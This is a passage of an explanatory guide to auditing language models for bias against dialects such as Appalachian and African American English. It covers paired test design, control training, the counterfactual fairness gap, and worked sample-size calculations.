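| Appalachian English | Job applications | The benefit reaches a new dialect |
| Appalachian English | Renting a flat | The benefit reaches both together |

The developer must keep Appalachian English and housing out of the new training data, including any model-written prompts. As a control, a second copy of the model should receive the same number of extra comparisons on an unrelated subject.

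Native speakers should write each request in their dialect first and then put it into SAE, and another speaker should check that the meaning is the same. Artificial dialect can understate or overstate the effect of real dialect. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, it understates the effect of real AAE on language models, but the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested penalised rule-generated AAE more than AAE written by people. The requests should come from many writers, or the audit will measure the habits of a few. A third version in casual SAE would help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

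Some requests should have a correct answer, such as whether an applicant meets the listed requirements. Others should ask the model to rate the writer, both with each version shown alone and with the two side by side in each order. The auditor should report the average gap between the ratings and also the average size of the gap, ignoring which version scored higher. Kondapally and colleagues call the second figure the counterfactual fairness gap. If half the pairs favour SAE by one point and half favour AAE by one point, the first figure is 0 and the second is 1. Random variation also raises the second figure, so the auditor should have the model rate some identical texts twice to measure the gap that random variation produces on its own.

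For questions with a correct answer, only the pairs in which the model gets one version right and the other wrong provide evidence of a gap. Suppose 7% of pairs fail only in the dialect and 3% fail only in SAE, so accuracy is 4 points lower in the dialect. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level is about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}$$

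where *q* is the share of pairs with different results (0.10) and *d* is the gap (0.04). This gives about 490 pairs. Without pairing, an auditor comparing accuracies of 85% and 81% would need nearly 1,400 requests in each dialect. The number also depends on how erratic the model is. If 12% of pairs failed only in the dialect and 8% only in SAE, the gap would still be 4 points, but the audit would need about 980 pairs.

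Testing all four combinations at this level requires 1,960 pairs and carries up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A stricter threshold of 1.25% for each test lowers that chance to 5% but raises the requirement to about 700 pairs per combination. Showing that training closed a 4-point gap could take about twice as many pairs as detecting the gap once, because the measurements before and after training both contain error.

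The auditor should also record refusals, answer length, expressed confidence and results for groups left out of the new comparisons, in case the training has moved the bias there.
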